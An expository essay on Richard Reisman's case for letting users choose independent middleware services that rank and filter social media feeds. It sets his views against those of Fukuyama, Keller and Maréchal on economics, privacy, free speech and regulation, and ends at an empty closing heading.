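# Richard Reisman's case for user-chosen middleware on social media

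## The Stanford proposal and what Reisman added to it

Richard Reisman argues that large social media platforms should lose control over what appears in each user's feed. Users would choose independent services to rank and filter posts, and the platforms would still host the posts and connect people.

Reisman has a background in building media systems, including early online services. From 1998 to 2000, according to his blog notes *Infomediaries links* (2021), he was chief technology officer of a kind of "infomediary", a business that manages people's personal data and attention and bargains with companies on their behalf over the use of both. His biography at the Knight First Amendment Institute lists more than 50 media-technology patents, which were licensed by over 200 companies and are now in the public domain. He writes often for Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology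 and democracy, and is a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank formerly named Lincoln Network.

### Feeds, ranking and middleware

Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) host users' posts and connect users to one another. Each user sees a feed, which is a list of posts selected and ordered for that person. There are far more posts than anyone could read, so the platform's software ranks them by giving each a score that determines whether it appears near the top, far down or not at all. The software bases the score on the user's earlier clicks and likes and on other people's reactions to the post. The user's reactions to the posts in the feed then affect later scores.

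In his April 2021 essay *The Internet Beyond Social Media Thought-Robber Barons*, Reisman objects to the platforms setting the aim of this loop. They earn money from advertising, so they tune the scores to keep people looking at the screen, which may have little to do with what those people would value seeing.

Platforms also moderate content. In October 2021, Reisman debated the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, the Stanford lawyer Daphne Keller and Nathalie Maréchal of Ranking Digital Rights, a group that studies technology companies. Justin Hendrix published the debate as *Reconciling Social Media & Democracy* (2021). Maréchal gave a working definition of moderation as setting the rules for content, finding what breaks them and acting on it. Keller doubted that anyone could keep moderation separate from ranking for long, because a platform can deal with an offending post by pushing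 it down the feed. She thought a useful outside provider would probably want to do both.

Middleware is third-party software that sits between a user and a platform and acts on the user's choices. A filtering service is middleware that ranks, labels or hides posts for the users who choose it. Under Reisman's proposal, a platform would still store and deliver all posts, but a service that the user had picked and could drop would score them. Separate firms would host the posts and filter the feeds, a change he calls unbundling.

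### The loaded weapon

The word "middleware" entered this debate through Stanford University. Its Program on Democracy and the Internet convened a working group in January 2020 to study the power of Google, Facebook, Amazon, Twitter and Apple, and the group published the *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale* that November. Fukuyama, who led the group, recalled in the 2021 debate that it had started by working on antitrust. It changed course after deciding that antitrust law, which looks for economic harm, did not address its main worry, which was that Google, Facebook and Twitter had become the main channels for political speech in the United States.

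The idea reached a wide public in the January/February 2021 issue of Foreign Affairs, where Fukuyama, the legal scholar Barak Richman and the Stanford engineering professor Ashish Goel published *How to Save Democracy From Technology* (2021). They compared the platforms' power to a loaded weapon on a table. The people now at the table will probably leave it alone, but someone with worse intentions could come along later, and democracies normally build checks on power rather than trust the good character of whoever holds it.

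Fukuyama aimed this at people who liked what the platforms were doing. Activists in 2020 were pressing Twitter to flag Donald Trump's claims of a stolen election, and Twitter had begun to do so. In a December 2020 interview with ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, Fukuyama raised the possibility that a conservative media empire would buy Twitter and begin flagging things in the opposite direction. Elon Musk bought the company less than two years later, though he was not quite the kind of owner Fukuyama had described. In the 2021 debate Fukuyama cited a precedent from older media, in which elected populists in Hungary and Poland took over public broadcasters and inherited the trust people had learned to place in them.

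The argument requires only that a platform could swing an election and that users would have trouble noticing, not proof that one ever has. The Foreign Affairs article stressed the second point with the example of Rupert Murdoch. Readers of a Wall Street Journal editorial know that he owns the paper, but if he owned Facebook, he could adjust its ranking without anyone outside the company seeing the change.

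The group wanted Congress to make platforms open their systems to middleware, and wanted a new federal agency to supervise the market. Fukuyama told ProMarket that the group would have abandoned the plan if Trump had won in 2020, because the agency might have done whatever the president wanted. So the remedy did depend on who held power, at least at first, and Trump has since returned to office.

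### The remedies the group rejected

The obvious alternative to middleware was to break up the platforms. In the 2021 debate, Fukuyama said this would take ten years in the courts, and he expected one of the "baby Facebooks" to replace the old company because of network effects (a service gains value for each user as more people join it). He had been less sure of that a year earlier, when he told ProMarket that splitting Facebook and Google into a dozen companies would solve the problem but was politically and legally out of reach. If one of the new companies would become dominant again, a break-up is futile. Otherwise it is only very hard to achieve, and the case for preferring middleware rests on feasibility alone.

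He also distrusted any attempt to extend antitrust law to political aims, because an administration could use such a law against its enemies. He thought Trump's first administration had probably done so when it tried to block AT&T's purchase of Time Warner.

He thought data portability, the right to move one's data from one platform to another, was good in the abstract but unworkable in practice. Names and email addresses are easy to move, but the valuable part is the metadata, the record of a person's likes, clicks and searches, which takes a different form on every platform. It is unclear, for example, what a Twitter like would become on Facebook. He pointed out that Americans had spent twenty years trying to make medical records portable, without success.

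Fukuyama favoured privacy law for its own sake. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts companies from using data for purposes other than the one they collected it for. But Facebook and Google already hold enormous amounts of data, so a limit on new collection might hurt their challengers more than it hurt them. In *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), Fukuyama added that such limits might do little to stop a platform from amplifying or burying political messages. He thought the remaining option in his article *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021), direct regulation of content, was hopeless in a country as divided as the United States.

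The case against portability also applies to middleware. To rank well, a filtering service needs much of the same metadata, and someone has to extract it from the platform in a form the service can use.

### From ranking to labels

The group's report left open how much of the platform's work middleware should take over. At one extreme, the platform would become a "dumb pipe" and the middleware company would supply both the rankings and the user interface. At the other, middleware would only add tags to a feed the platform had already ranked. Fukuyama told ProMarket that the companies would fight the strong version "tooth and nail" and that the weak version might not intervene enough. He expected something in between.

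By July 2021 he had come to favor the lighter version of middleware, which he wrote in *The Future of Platform Power* was the only one that was politically feasible. Platforms already spend heavily to filter out pornography, graphic violence and criminal incitement, and he argued that small firms could not take over that work. Middleware would therefore have to operate on top of the platforms' filtering and deal with political content.

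Goel demonstrated this at a conference of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Reisman described the demonstration in *Progress Toward Re-Architecting Social Media to Serve Society* (2021). Goel's Chrome extension for Twitter offered a handful of labelling services. When the user clicked on one, its labels appeared at the top of the posts it had labelled, and the rest of the feed stayed as Twitter had arranged it. One service might mark a post as needing context, while a stricter one might mark the same post as misleading and hide the text, perhaps with a button to reveal it.

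Privacy was one reason for the retreat. Ranking needs personal data, and the group had encountered concerns that many small filtering services, some of them poorly funded, would not keep it safe. In the October debate, Keller asked whether a filtering service she signed up for on Facebook would get to see her cousin's breastfeeding photo, even though the cousin never agreed to that. But a service that cannot see friends' private posts will do a worse job than Facebook, which can. The other reason was tactical, since labels posed little threat to the platforms or their revenue. Fukuyama and Goel said they hoped to add scoring and ranking later.

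This was a large concession, because the loaded weapon is the power to amplify and bury posts, and labels leave that power with the platform. A labelling service cannot bring a post to a user's attention if Twitter has deleted it or ranked it so low that the user never reaches it. Fukuyama wrote that the problem of deleted posts needed much more thought. Kate Starbird, a University of Washington researcher on the conference panel, doubted that labels would do much even for the posts people do see. She thought the harm came from the algorithms that recommend and amplify posts, and she cited studies suggesting that labels are ineffective and can provoke reactions that increase polarisation.

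Fukuyama was still defending the general idea in March 2023, under the title *Why Middleware Is the Only Solution to Platform Power*.

### What was already Reisman's

Reisman credits the Stanford group with bringing the idea to policymakers' attention and explaining why it mattered for democracy. He also adopted the group's term, "middleware", and its plan for filtering services to work inside existing platforms and be funded by a share of the platforms' advertising revenue. He had held the idea of user-controlled filtering for much longer, and says in the April 2021 essay that his proposals had been incubating since around 1970. Around 1990 he saw a working market of the kind he wanted in financial data, where customers could choose among competing tools for analyzing market information. He says that in 2002–3 he produced a full design for a system in which large numbers of people would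 develop and judge ideas for innovation together, and that it contained most of the features he now proposes for social media.

Reisman names three other people who proposed similar ideas before the Stanford group met. Stephen Wolfram, the computer scientist and software entrepreneur, told a US Senate subcommittee in June 2019 that a platform could reduce each post to a set of numerical features and let outside "final ranking providers" put the posts in order. He also suggested "constraint providers", which would set rules for the platform's own ranking system. Two months later Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, went further in *Protocols, Not Platforms*. He proposed replacing the closed platform with open technical rules, like those behind email, so that anyone could build any part of the service, including filters. In December 2019 Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive,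 announced that the company would fund a team of up to five people to develop an open standard for social media that Twitter itself would eventually use. Dorsey cited both Wolfram and Masnick, and the project was named Bluesky.

Reisman thinks Masnick's scheme would give filters more independence, but that the approach of Wolfram and the Stanford group would be easier to reach from the current system. He would therefore start with the second approach and open the system up gradually. He uses "middleware" loosely enough to cover both.

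### Where Reisman and Fukuyama differ

Fukuyama wants to make the platforms less powerful. "We just want to reduce that power," he says in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021), and he disclaims any hope of ridding American politics of falsehood. Reisman also wants to reduce the platforms' power and to secure what he calls freedom of impression, a listener's freedom to decide what reaches their attention. But he expects discussion to improve as well. In notes for a 2024 talk, *Middleware Agents for Distributed Control of Internet Services*, he adds two aims to individual choice. Middleware should help restore social mediation, the process by which other people, communities and institutions pass on, judge and add context to what is said, and it should use reputation to give more weight to the judgments of people whom others trust. Reisman therefore has more to prove than Fukuyama, because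 his case depends on a good number of users choosing well, while Fukuyama's requires only that users can take control of their feeds from the platforms, even if they then choose badly.

Labels alone could never achieve that ambition, because promoting a thoughtful post from an unfamiliar source requires moving it up the feed. After the November conference, Reisman proposed starting with labels, then adding scoring and ranking, and then creating cooperatives that would hold users' data for them, so that stronger filtering would be compatible with privacy. Fukuyama and Goel also hoped to reach ranking, so they and Reisman disagree mainly about how soon to do it and whether a scheme that starts with labels will ever move past them.

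Fukuyama and Reisman disagree more deeply about interoperability, the ability of separate systems to exchange posts and work together. Fukuyama thinks the platforms are too different from one another to achieve it. Reisman envisions a common network, ten or twenty years from now, where anyone can post and each user's filters decide what that user sees. He cites email and the financial markets as systems that already mix central and local control. On such a network, he would block outright only plainly criminal material. The two men are partly talking about different things. Fukuyama's example is a user's history of likes, which is hard to translate between platforms, whereas email providers exchange messages without translating anyone's history. But the email comparison only partly supports Reisman's case, because the filters he wants would rank posts by the reactions of trusted people, and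 Fukuyama says that kind of data can't be transferred. When Reisman said in the October debate that metadata would matter more to these services than the content of posts, Keller replied that she was "scared" to hear it, because she did not know how one company would hand such data to a competitor or how to protect users who had never signed up.

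## Why Reisman would separate filtering from the platform, and how it would work

Reisman wants to break up the large platforms by function instead of by size. His April 2021 essay makes an economic argument for splitting filtering from hosting:

1. Posting and reading have strong network effects.
2. Filtering has weak ones.
3. Advertising rewards a platform for holding people's attention, whether or not they value what they see.
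4. Filtering services that had to compete for users would serve them better.
5. So filtering should move to independent services, while posting and reading stay on large shared networks.

### The economic argument

Speakers want to reach everyone willing to listen, and listeners want access to everyone who interests them, so both go where the others already are. Reisman infers that a new network with better filtering would struggle to attract enough people to be useful. If it did grow, it would face Facebook's problem of filtering for a huge and varied public. He thinks filters don't need many users to be useful, because they are personal. Someone who screens out football scores gets the same benefit whether or not anybody else does, so many filtering services could share one network, including small ones for narrow tastes.

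Reisman's precedent is the break-up of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, which separated equipment from service and local calls from long-distance calls. For social media, he would move the existing filtering software and staff into one or more new companies, perhaps with open-source code. Only platforms above a certain size would have to do this.

The claim that filtering has weak network effects is the least convincing part of this argument. A platform predicts what a user will like partly from the behaviour of similar users, so its ranking can improve as more people join. Reisman's preferred filters would depend on other people even more, since they would rank posts by the reactions of those the user trusts. Katrina Ligett, a computer scientist at the Hebrew University, told the November 2021 Stanford conference that data on how posts travel between people is more valuable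 pooled than split up. In *How Third-Party Social Media Middleware Can Protect Contextual Privacy*, Reisman (2023) cites her in support of his design, but her point also counts against his premise. If each service kept its own data, the largest would rank best, attract more users and increase its lead. Filtering has weak network effects only if every service can draw on the same pool. Reisman compares picking a filter to picking a default search engine, but this does little to support his claim, because Google has dominated search for two decades even though switching is easy.

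Moderation also has economies of scale. In the October 2021 debate that Hendrix published, Maréchal pointed out that moderation takes a lot of specialised human labour across many languages and cultures. She suspected that it is a natural monopoly, meaning that one large supplier can serve the market more cheaply than several. She thought competition in ranking would be easier because ranking is mostly automated. Reisman roughly accepts this division between moderation and ranking. He would leave illegal material to central control and discretionary choices to ranking, and he admits that the cases in between are hard.

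The premise about advertising is easier to defend. Newspapers traditionally kept their editors apart from the people who sold advertisements, and Reisman asks why nobody insists on the same separation at far more powerful companies. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice-president for global affairs, wrote in March 2021 that platforms should give users more control themselves, but Reisman expects advertising revenue to keep discouraging them from doing so. He and Chris Riley conceded in a February 2022 article for Tech Policy Press that platforms had resisted this pressure to some extent, for instance by investing more in moderation and slowing the spread of suspicious posts.

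Separating the filters from the platform removes this incentive only if the new filtering services earn their money differently. The Stanford group proposed paying them a share of advertising revenue, but Maréchal objected that this would still reward engagement, as Reisman (2021) acknowledges in his summary of her essay in *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media*. In the debate, Reisman said that separation alone would achieve only "a little bit of decoupling".

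Competition helps users only if they choose services for their quality. Reisman, Fukuyama and Keller contributed to a paper that followed an April 2024 symposium on middleware, held by the Foundation for American Innovation and Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. In that paper, *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) warn that most users may never look for a service, so the winners could be the firms with the cheapest marketing and the most addictive features. Reisman argues that even if people picked filters at random, a variety of filters would make it harder for one sensational post to spread through everybody's feed at once.

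### From post to feed

Under the 2021 plan, the platform would supply posts with almost no selection of its own. It could sort them by simple categories such as named friends, place or subject, and put the newest first. If there were still too many, it could send a random sample.

Each filtering service would then score the posts for its own purpose. A program Reisman calls a "feed mixer" would combine the scores into a single feed. In *Beyond the State of the Art in Social Media (and AI)* (2025), he compares the mixer to a sound engineer's mixing desk. The user would decide how much weight each service gets and could save sets of weights as presets, perhaps one for work and one for relaxing.

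In an invented example, a user gives a newspaper's service a weight of 0.5, a hobby club's service 0.3 and a harassment screen 0.2. Each service scores every post from 0 to 1, and a 1 from the harassment screen means that the post is harmless. The mixer multiplies each score by its service's weight and adds the results. If a news report scores 0.9 from the newspaper, 0.1 from the club and 1.0 from the harassment screen, its total is (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 1.0) = 0.68.

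| Post | Newspaper's score | Hobby club's score | Harassment screen's score | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Hobby post | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Abusive post | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

In the evening, the user switches to the preset in the last column, and the hobby post moves to the top without any service changing a score or the platform doing anything.

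The abusive post comes last under both presets, but in the evening it is only 0.02 behind the news report. Because the mixer adds the weighted scores, another abusive post that got 1.0 from both the newspaper and the club would total 0.8 and lead the feed under either preset, even with a zero from the harassment screen. To protect people properly, a mixer would have to give the screen a veto, for example by multiplying the total by the screen's score. The services would also need a common scale, since one service's 0.9 might mean the same as another's 0.6. Reisman suggests that ratings should include how strongly a label applies and how confident the rater is.

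Few people will want to adjust weights, so Reisman would let them choose a service by brand, as viewers pick CNN or Fox News without studying either channel's editorial policy. In a January 2025 post on the same blog, he imagines the New York Times offering a service that ranks posts from across a network by the reactions of the paper's subscribers, other readers or editors. A user who distrusted the editors could rely on the readers' reactions alone. Churches, universities, sports leagues and local papers could offer similar services, and the smaller ones could rent the software from a shared supplier.

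Someone could also leave every decision to one trusted service. That service would have much the same power over the person's feed as Facebook has now, but the person could drop it without losing friends or followers.

### Ranking down instead of removing

Reisman regards nearly all moderation as a form of ranking, since a very low score keeps a post out of feeds about as well as deletion would. He calls this "downranking with extreme prejudice". Anyone who asks for the post directly can still open it, unless it is illegal.

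Reisman prefers low scores to deletion because deleting a post removes it for everybody, while a low score affects only the people who chose the service that gave it. They can change services if they disagree. A mixer can also weigh one service's low score against another's high one, but not if the platform has already deleted the post.

Ranking posts down works less well when the harm comes from what other people see. If a mob is passing around someone's home address, hiding the posts from the victim does little to protect them. Hogg and colleagues make this point about harassment in general, and they expect large platforms to keep moderating illegal, violent and threatening material centrally even if they allow middleware.

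### Handling the volume

Keller supports middleware, but in her July 2021 reply to Fukuyama she listed four problems that someone has to solve first: the technology, the revenue, the cost of moderation and the privacy of users' friends. She left the engineering to others and called herself a cautious optimist, because Twitter was working on the technology and Wolfram had told the Senate it could be done.

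Hogg and colleagues consider a start-up that wants to replace X's ranking completely. It would have to take in every post on X, perhaps 500 million a day or nearly 6,000 a second, and index them all by subject and popularity. It would also have to choose from hundreds of millions of posts in a fraction of a second each time a user opened the app. Hogg and colleagues conclude that a small firm could not afford this without help, and that video would be far harder.

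One way around the problem is for a few large firms to index everything once and serve many small filtering services, as Bluesky's design allows. Alternatively, the services could run their software on the platform's own servers. They would then not need to copy the data, but the platform would have to become something like a cloud-computing company. The contributors doubt that any platform would do so without payment or a legal requirement.

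The easiest method is to intercept the posts that the platform has picked and rearrange them before they reach the screen. Academic researchers do this in experiments without the platforms' permission. Such a service can remove posts or add some from elsewhere but, like a labelling service, it cannot bring up a good post that the platform did not pick.

### Paying for it

Keller's second worry was that nobody would build these services without a profit motive. Fukuyama raised the same problem in the 2021 debate, asking why middleware did not already exist if people wanted it so much. NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, was trying to sell something similar, but he was unsure whether the company would last.

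Reisman lists several ways to fund middleware services: a share of the platform's advertising revenue, user fees, public or charitable funding, and publishers who run a service to promote their brand. He argues that sharing revenue need not cost the platforms anything, because better feeds could bring in more users and activity. Maréchal doubted that users would pay and expected governments and foundations to impose their own priorities.

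His more unusual proposal is "reverse metering", which the media critic Jeff Jarvis suggested in 2011. A household's electricity meter can run backwards when its solar panels feed power into the grid. Similarly, a user's bill would fall when the user looked at advertisements or let advertisers use personal data. In an invented example, a user who earned $4 in credit towards a $5 monthly fee would pay $1. Users would say which kinds of advertisement they accept, and a service would negotiate for them and receive part of the advertisers' money.

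This only partly answers Maréchal's objection, since the service could still earn more when its users watched more advertisements. But users would set the terms and could see what their attention was worth. Reisman also wants a "ratchet", a tax or mandate modelled on fuel-economy standards for cars, which would make platforms earn a slowly rising share of their revenue from users. He admits that his user-funded models are unproven and that the ratchet would be hard to get past regulators.

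By 2024 there was some evidence of demand. Hogg and colleagues point to Block Party, a tool that let Twitter users block harassers in bulk. Some users paid for it even though it had a free version, but it had to shut down after losing access to X's data. The contributors expect the first customers to be people with a similarly pressing need, because most users rarely change default settings.

### Sharing the cost of moderation

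Facebook employs tens of thousands of people to moderate posts in dozens of languages, and no small service could match that. Keller thought services could share some of the work. If a risqué Brazilian song goes viral, someone could translate the lyrics once and put them in a shared database, and each service could then decide what to do about the song. But facts and judgments are hard to separate. If the database also included the big platforms' verdicts along with their translations, every service might end up making the same decisions.

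Her precedent was the Internet Content Rating Association, which tried in the early 2000s to let people filter the web through lists drawn up by groups they trusted. A parishioner might have used a church's list of sites to block, while someone else might have blocked most sexual content but kept health information that Planned Parenthood had approved. The groups never made the lists, because the work was tedious and nobody paid for it.

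Reisman replies that users have already done most of the work for free by liking, sharing, ignoring and complaining about posts. A service could infer quality from those reactions if it could determine whose judgment to trust. He cites research by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which groups of ordinary people rated the reliability of news almost as accurately as experts. Such reactions would help with ranking, but less so for a new post that few people have seen or one that only a small group understands.

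Language models have reduced some of these costs since Keller wrote. A model can translate the Brazilian song very cheaply. Models have more difficulty identifying what a flag or a shirt colour means to a particular audience this month, and judging it by the service's standards instead of the model developer's. Whether a small service can rely on a model depends on its error rate and price. At a hypothetical hundredth of a cent per post, checking everything on X would cost $50,000 a day, though a service that checked only the posts already picked for its users would pay far less. If hundreds of services rented the same two or three models, they might also reach the same decisions, which was Keller's fear about the shared database. Reisman expects AI to make filtering services easier to use, but he wants the underlying judgments to come from people.

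### Friends' data

Keller's last problem was friends' privacy, the issue behind her question about her cousin's photo. Fukuyama proposed that filtering services should not see friends' private posts. Keller thought this would protect privacy but severely limit the filtering. In the data she cited, the average Facebook user had 328 friends, of whom only about 54 posted publicly, so a service might miss most of what it was supposed to filter. If her cousin called Covid vaccines a hoax in a private comment, the service could not filter it.

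She found the usual fixes clumsy. Asking every friend for consent would overwhelm people with requests from companies they had never heard of. Lawsuits come after the data has leaked, and the company may be abroad by then. Facebook could vet the services, but it would be policing its own competitors.

Reisman stressed metadata in the October debate partly in answer to this. Services would learn who had reacted to a post, and how, without reading it, and the platform could remove the names. The idea scared Keller, who thought it made the privacy problem harder because metadata often identifies people. Reisman wondered whether such data was private, since people have always earned reputations by how they behave. He pointed to Google, which ranks web pages by the links between them. Keller answered that behaviour on the public web was a poor guide to behaviour in private Facebook accounts, and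 Reisman agreed that it "gets tricky".

By the end of that month, in *Infomediaries links*, he had accepted that giving this data to independent services was a concern. His 2023 essay describes the solution he later developed, which splits middleware into two layers. A few large "data infomediaries" would hold the sensitive data under strict accreditation. They would be fiduciaries, with a legal duty to act in users' interests, and could share data among themselves. Many small filtering services would work on top of them. An infomediary might give a service limited access to the data for a set time and purpose. Reisman thinks it may be simpler and safer to "send the algorithm to the data". The service would submit its ranking software, and the infomediary would run it and release only the rankings.

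This deals well with Keller's fear of a disreputable company taking her cousin's photos. It also fixes the weak premise in Reisman's economic argument, because small services could use the same pool of data as large ones. But the rankings would have to go straight to the user. Otherwise, a dishonest service could submit software that gave a high score to any post mentioning, say, a pregnancy, and learn from the results which friends had written about one.

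The cousin's consent is still a problem, because she never agreed to let an infomediary hold her posts either. Reisman borrows the Cornell scholar Helen Nissenbaum's idea that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. On that view, using the cousin's posts to arrange her friends' feeds might be acceptable, but selling them to a political campaign would not be. Somebody would still have to decide which uses are acceptable and enforce that decision against a few companies that would hold much of what the platforms hold now. Hogg and colleagues include the two-layer design as one possible approach, and say it is unclear what authority, if any, would monitor middleware for security and privacy.

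## Why he gives the choice to users and not to platforms or the state

Reisman's economic argument is about which arrangement would serve users best. He also argues that users have a right to decide what they see, and that neither a platform nor a government can properly make that decision for them.

### Freedom of impression

He calls this right freedom of impression, which he defines in *Protecting Freedom of Thought by Deciding What Information You Consume* (2024) as the freedom to choose whom to listen to and whom to associate with online. It protects potential listeners, including those who would rather not listen, whereas freedom of speech protects speakers.

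Reisman thinks the idea of letting users choose sounds unfamiliar because people took that freedom for granted. In the eighteenth-century coffee houses that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas described, anyone who disliked the conversation could go elsewhere. Newspaper and television audiences had little say over the content, but they still picked the paper or the channel. On a large platform, people can choose whom to follow, but not which posts reach them.

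"Reach" is an advertising term for the number of people who see a message. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, argued in 2018 that a right to speak does not include a right to reach. A platform could therefore leave a post up without promoting it, and Twitter later relied on that distinction. In *From Freedom of Speech and Reach to Freedom of Expression and Impression* (2023), Reisman objects that reach describes what speakers and advertisers want and leaves out the listener.

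Suppose 10,000 people follow a writer and 500 of them see a post. Reisman thinks the writer may have a fair complaint if the platform buried the post, but not if the other 9,500 followers had chosen filters that ranked it low, because people have always been free not to listen.

### Three points of control

A platform can block a post by removing it or banning its author. It can choose which posts each user sees. It can also slow down sharing, for instance by asking people whether they have read an article before they repost it.

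Reisman thinks platforms turn to blocking too readily and wants it to be a last resort. He considers friction less harsh and closer to the way communities have traditionally influenced what spreads, but he complains that platforms apply it with little transparency. He wants users or their agents to choose what appears in users' feeds.

Freedom of impression determines only who should control the selection of posts, not who should control friction. Friction slows the people who share a post, so it also delays the post for listeners who wanted it at once, and no single listener can set it for a whole network. In the October 2021 debate that Hendrix published, Reisman suggested "some level of coordinated flow control" to stop posts from spreading faster than filters could handle, but he did not say who would coordinate it.

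Blocking would also stay centralized, at least for illegal posts. Keller warned in the debate that if the host removed a post by mistake or under quiet government pressure, every filtering service would lose it. Fukuyama said Facebook was already taking down criticism of Prime Minister Narendra Modi in India. Reisman responded by proposing provisional removals. The host would hold the post instead of deleting it, explain its decision and hear appeals, sometimes under a deadline.

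### From too many posts to the listener's choice

Reisman's argument that selection belongs to users has six steps:

1. Nobody can read everything that people post, so someone has to filter it.
2. Whoever controls the filter shapes what people hear.
3. Platforms have no legitimate claim to that control.
4. In the United States, the First Amendment bars the government from taking it.
5. A listener who declines to listen violates no speaker's rights.
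6. So the choice belongs to listeners, who may delegate it to services they trust.

In arguing against platform control, Reisman cites the legal scholar Molly Land's view that "platform law", the rules a company makes and enforces over its users' speech, is inherently authoritarian. After buying Twitter, Musk suspended several journalists and later reinstated many of them following a poll of users. Reisman compares the poll to a Roman crowd voting on a gladiator. He doesn't think a better owner or a responsible board would solve the problem, because communities and cultures differ too much for one set of rules to suit them all.

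Reisman argues that a dominant platform may be the only way to reach the communities a person cares about, so it is not enough to say that users accepted its rules when they joined and can leave if they dislike them. His argument is convincing for Facebook but much less so for a small forum, which is a good reason to apply any remedy only to large platforms.

The claim that listeners may refuse speech is the most secure, and American law supports it. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop mailing them advertisements they found sexually provocative. The Court held that nobody has a right to press even good ideas on an unwilling recipient. But the right to refuse mail doesn't entitle anyone to receive what a company would rather not send. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so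 users have no constitutional claim against a platform that hides a post from them. Freedom of impression would bind platforms only if a legislature wrote it into law.

Reisman reaches this conclusion by elimination, so it also depends on ruling out other candidates, such as the local community. On Mastodon, a network of separately run servers, each server's administrators set the rules for its members. Reisman considers this an improvement because people can move to another server, but he says they still live under "a hopefully-benevolent dictator".

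Under delegation, a user authorises a service to make filtering decisions and can withdraw that authority at any time. This works well for someone who has picked a service. If most people keep the platform's default filter, however, the platform still selects for them. Reisman could say that they now have a real alternative, but not switching is a weaker kind of consent than choosing.

### The policy clause in Section 230

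Reisman and Chris Riley, then a senior fellow at the R Street Institute think tank, find support for user choice in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The section is best known for twenty-six words that stop courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. Brookings' *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230* calls those words the section's key provision.

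In *Delegation, Or, The Twenty Nine Words That The Internet Forgot* (2022), Reisman and Riley cite an earlier clause in which Congress declared that US policy was to encourage technologies that "maximize user control over what information is received by individuals". They read the clause as an aspiration to freedom of impression. They also see a practical advantage, since a law that helps people control what they receive raises fewer free-speech problems than one about particular content.

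The clause is weaker support than their title suggests. A statement of policy can guide how a court reads a law, but it gives users no enforceable rights. The full clause also mentions families and schools, and Congress was thinking partly of software that parents could use to block pornography. The same list of policies commits Congress to an internet market free of federal and state regulation, which counts against forcing platforms to open up. Section 230 also protects platforms that remove material they find objectionable, so Congress was encouraging moderation by companies as well as filtering by users.

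### The case for leaving the power with platforms

In the 2021 debate, Keller explained why many thoughtful people would rather keep large platforms in charge. The First Amendment stops Congress from banning much of the false material about elections and Covid, but Facebook can remove it. People she knew on the platforms' safety teams could not imagine weakening that work by splitting it among many services.

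Keller found their view understandable but did not share it. If big companies enforce limits that the government may not impose, she said, the public loses both democratic accountability and constitutional protection. The companies also respond to advertisers and to any government that controls a lucrative market. She cited Apple's removal of the New York Times app from its Chinese app store under pressure from Beijing. Like Fukuyama, she preferred to take power over speech away from the companies.

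If users chose their own filters, some false health claims that a platform now removes would reach people who chose a permissive one. Reisman accepts this because he regards top-down control of people's "information diet" as paternalism that would damage free discussion.

Reisman asked Keller whether the First Amendment might already contain something like freedom of impression. She answered a slightly different question, saying that if Congress ordered platforms to amplify some kind of lawful speech less, courts would apply the same scrutiny as they would to a ban. A law therefore couldn't avoid that scrutiny by letting a post stay up but making platforms show it to fewer people. Reisman's plan avoids the problem because the user, rather than the government, decides what to amplify less.

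Maréchal defended the platforms' right to enforce their rules. Twitter had banned Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, and Fukuyama thought keeping a major party's presidential candidate off the service would be legal but illegitimate. Maréchal replied that the First Amendment protected Twitter's decision, that Trump could use other platforms, and that rules are pointless if powerful people are exempt. She said Twitter had removed a post by Nigeria's president under the same policies and had refused to back down when his government blocked the service.

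Reisman called her arguments "very sound" for the platforms as they then existed. His objection to bans applies to the common network he hopes for later, where a blocked user would lose access to everybody. So he cannot use freedom of impression to show that Twitter was wrong to ban Trump in 2021 unless he first shows that Twitter was already close to such a network.

Maréchal also asked what would make the platforms cooperate. Fukuyama and Keller both thought it would take a law. Keller believed the platforms had strong constitutional arguments against having to carry posts they reject. She said those arguments would be much weaker if a platform kept its own ranking and only had to let other services offer theirs. In *Lawful but Awful*, a response to Musk's bid for Twitter, she therefore favoured middleware over common-carriage rules. Those rules would treat a platform like a telephone company,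 which has to carry every lawful call.

### How much state power the plan needs

Reisman distrusts government control over speech and opposes letting the state decide which lawful posts people see, but he supports a good deal of regulation. He would require platforms above a certain size to separate filtering from hosting, and at the end of the debate he urged the other speakers to press jointly for a specialised agency.

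Requiring platforms to admit outside filters would give the state some of the power he distrusts. A rule covering every platform with more than, say, 50 million users does not depend on what anyone posts, and a court can check whether a company has obeyed it. But an agency would also have to decide which services are safe enough to handle private data and what platforms may charge them. A hostile administration could refuse to accredit services run by its critics. That is far less power than choosing which posts people see, but it is the kind of abuse that Fukuyama's group feared from a Trump administration. Congress could reduce the danger by writing the thresholds and standards into the law and leaving the agency little discretion.

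In his 2024 essay on freedom of thought, Reisman makes exceptions to user choice for controls on illegal content and for top-down measures to "bridge open" the feedback loops that produce echo chambers. The second exception is more awkward, because a government or platform that did this to lawful posts against a user's wishes would override the freedom he is defending. His argument is consistent only if users choose bridging, as in his 2023 proposal that filtering services compete partly on how well they do it.

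By July 2025 he was less inclined to rely on the US government. In *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, ‘Who Does It Serve?’* (2025), he suggests that where democracy is declining, people in other countries could build tools that "wedge services back open". These tools would not need a regulator's support, but platforms would be free to fight them.

### Courts and legislatures since the debate

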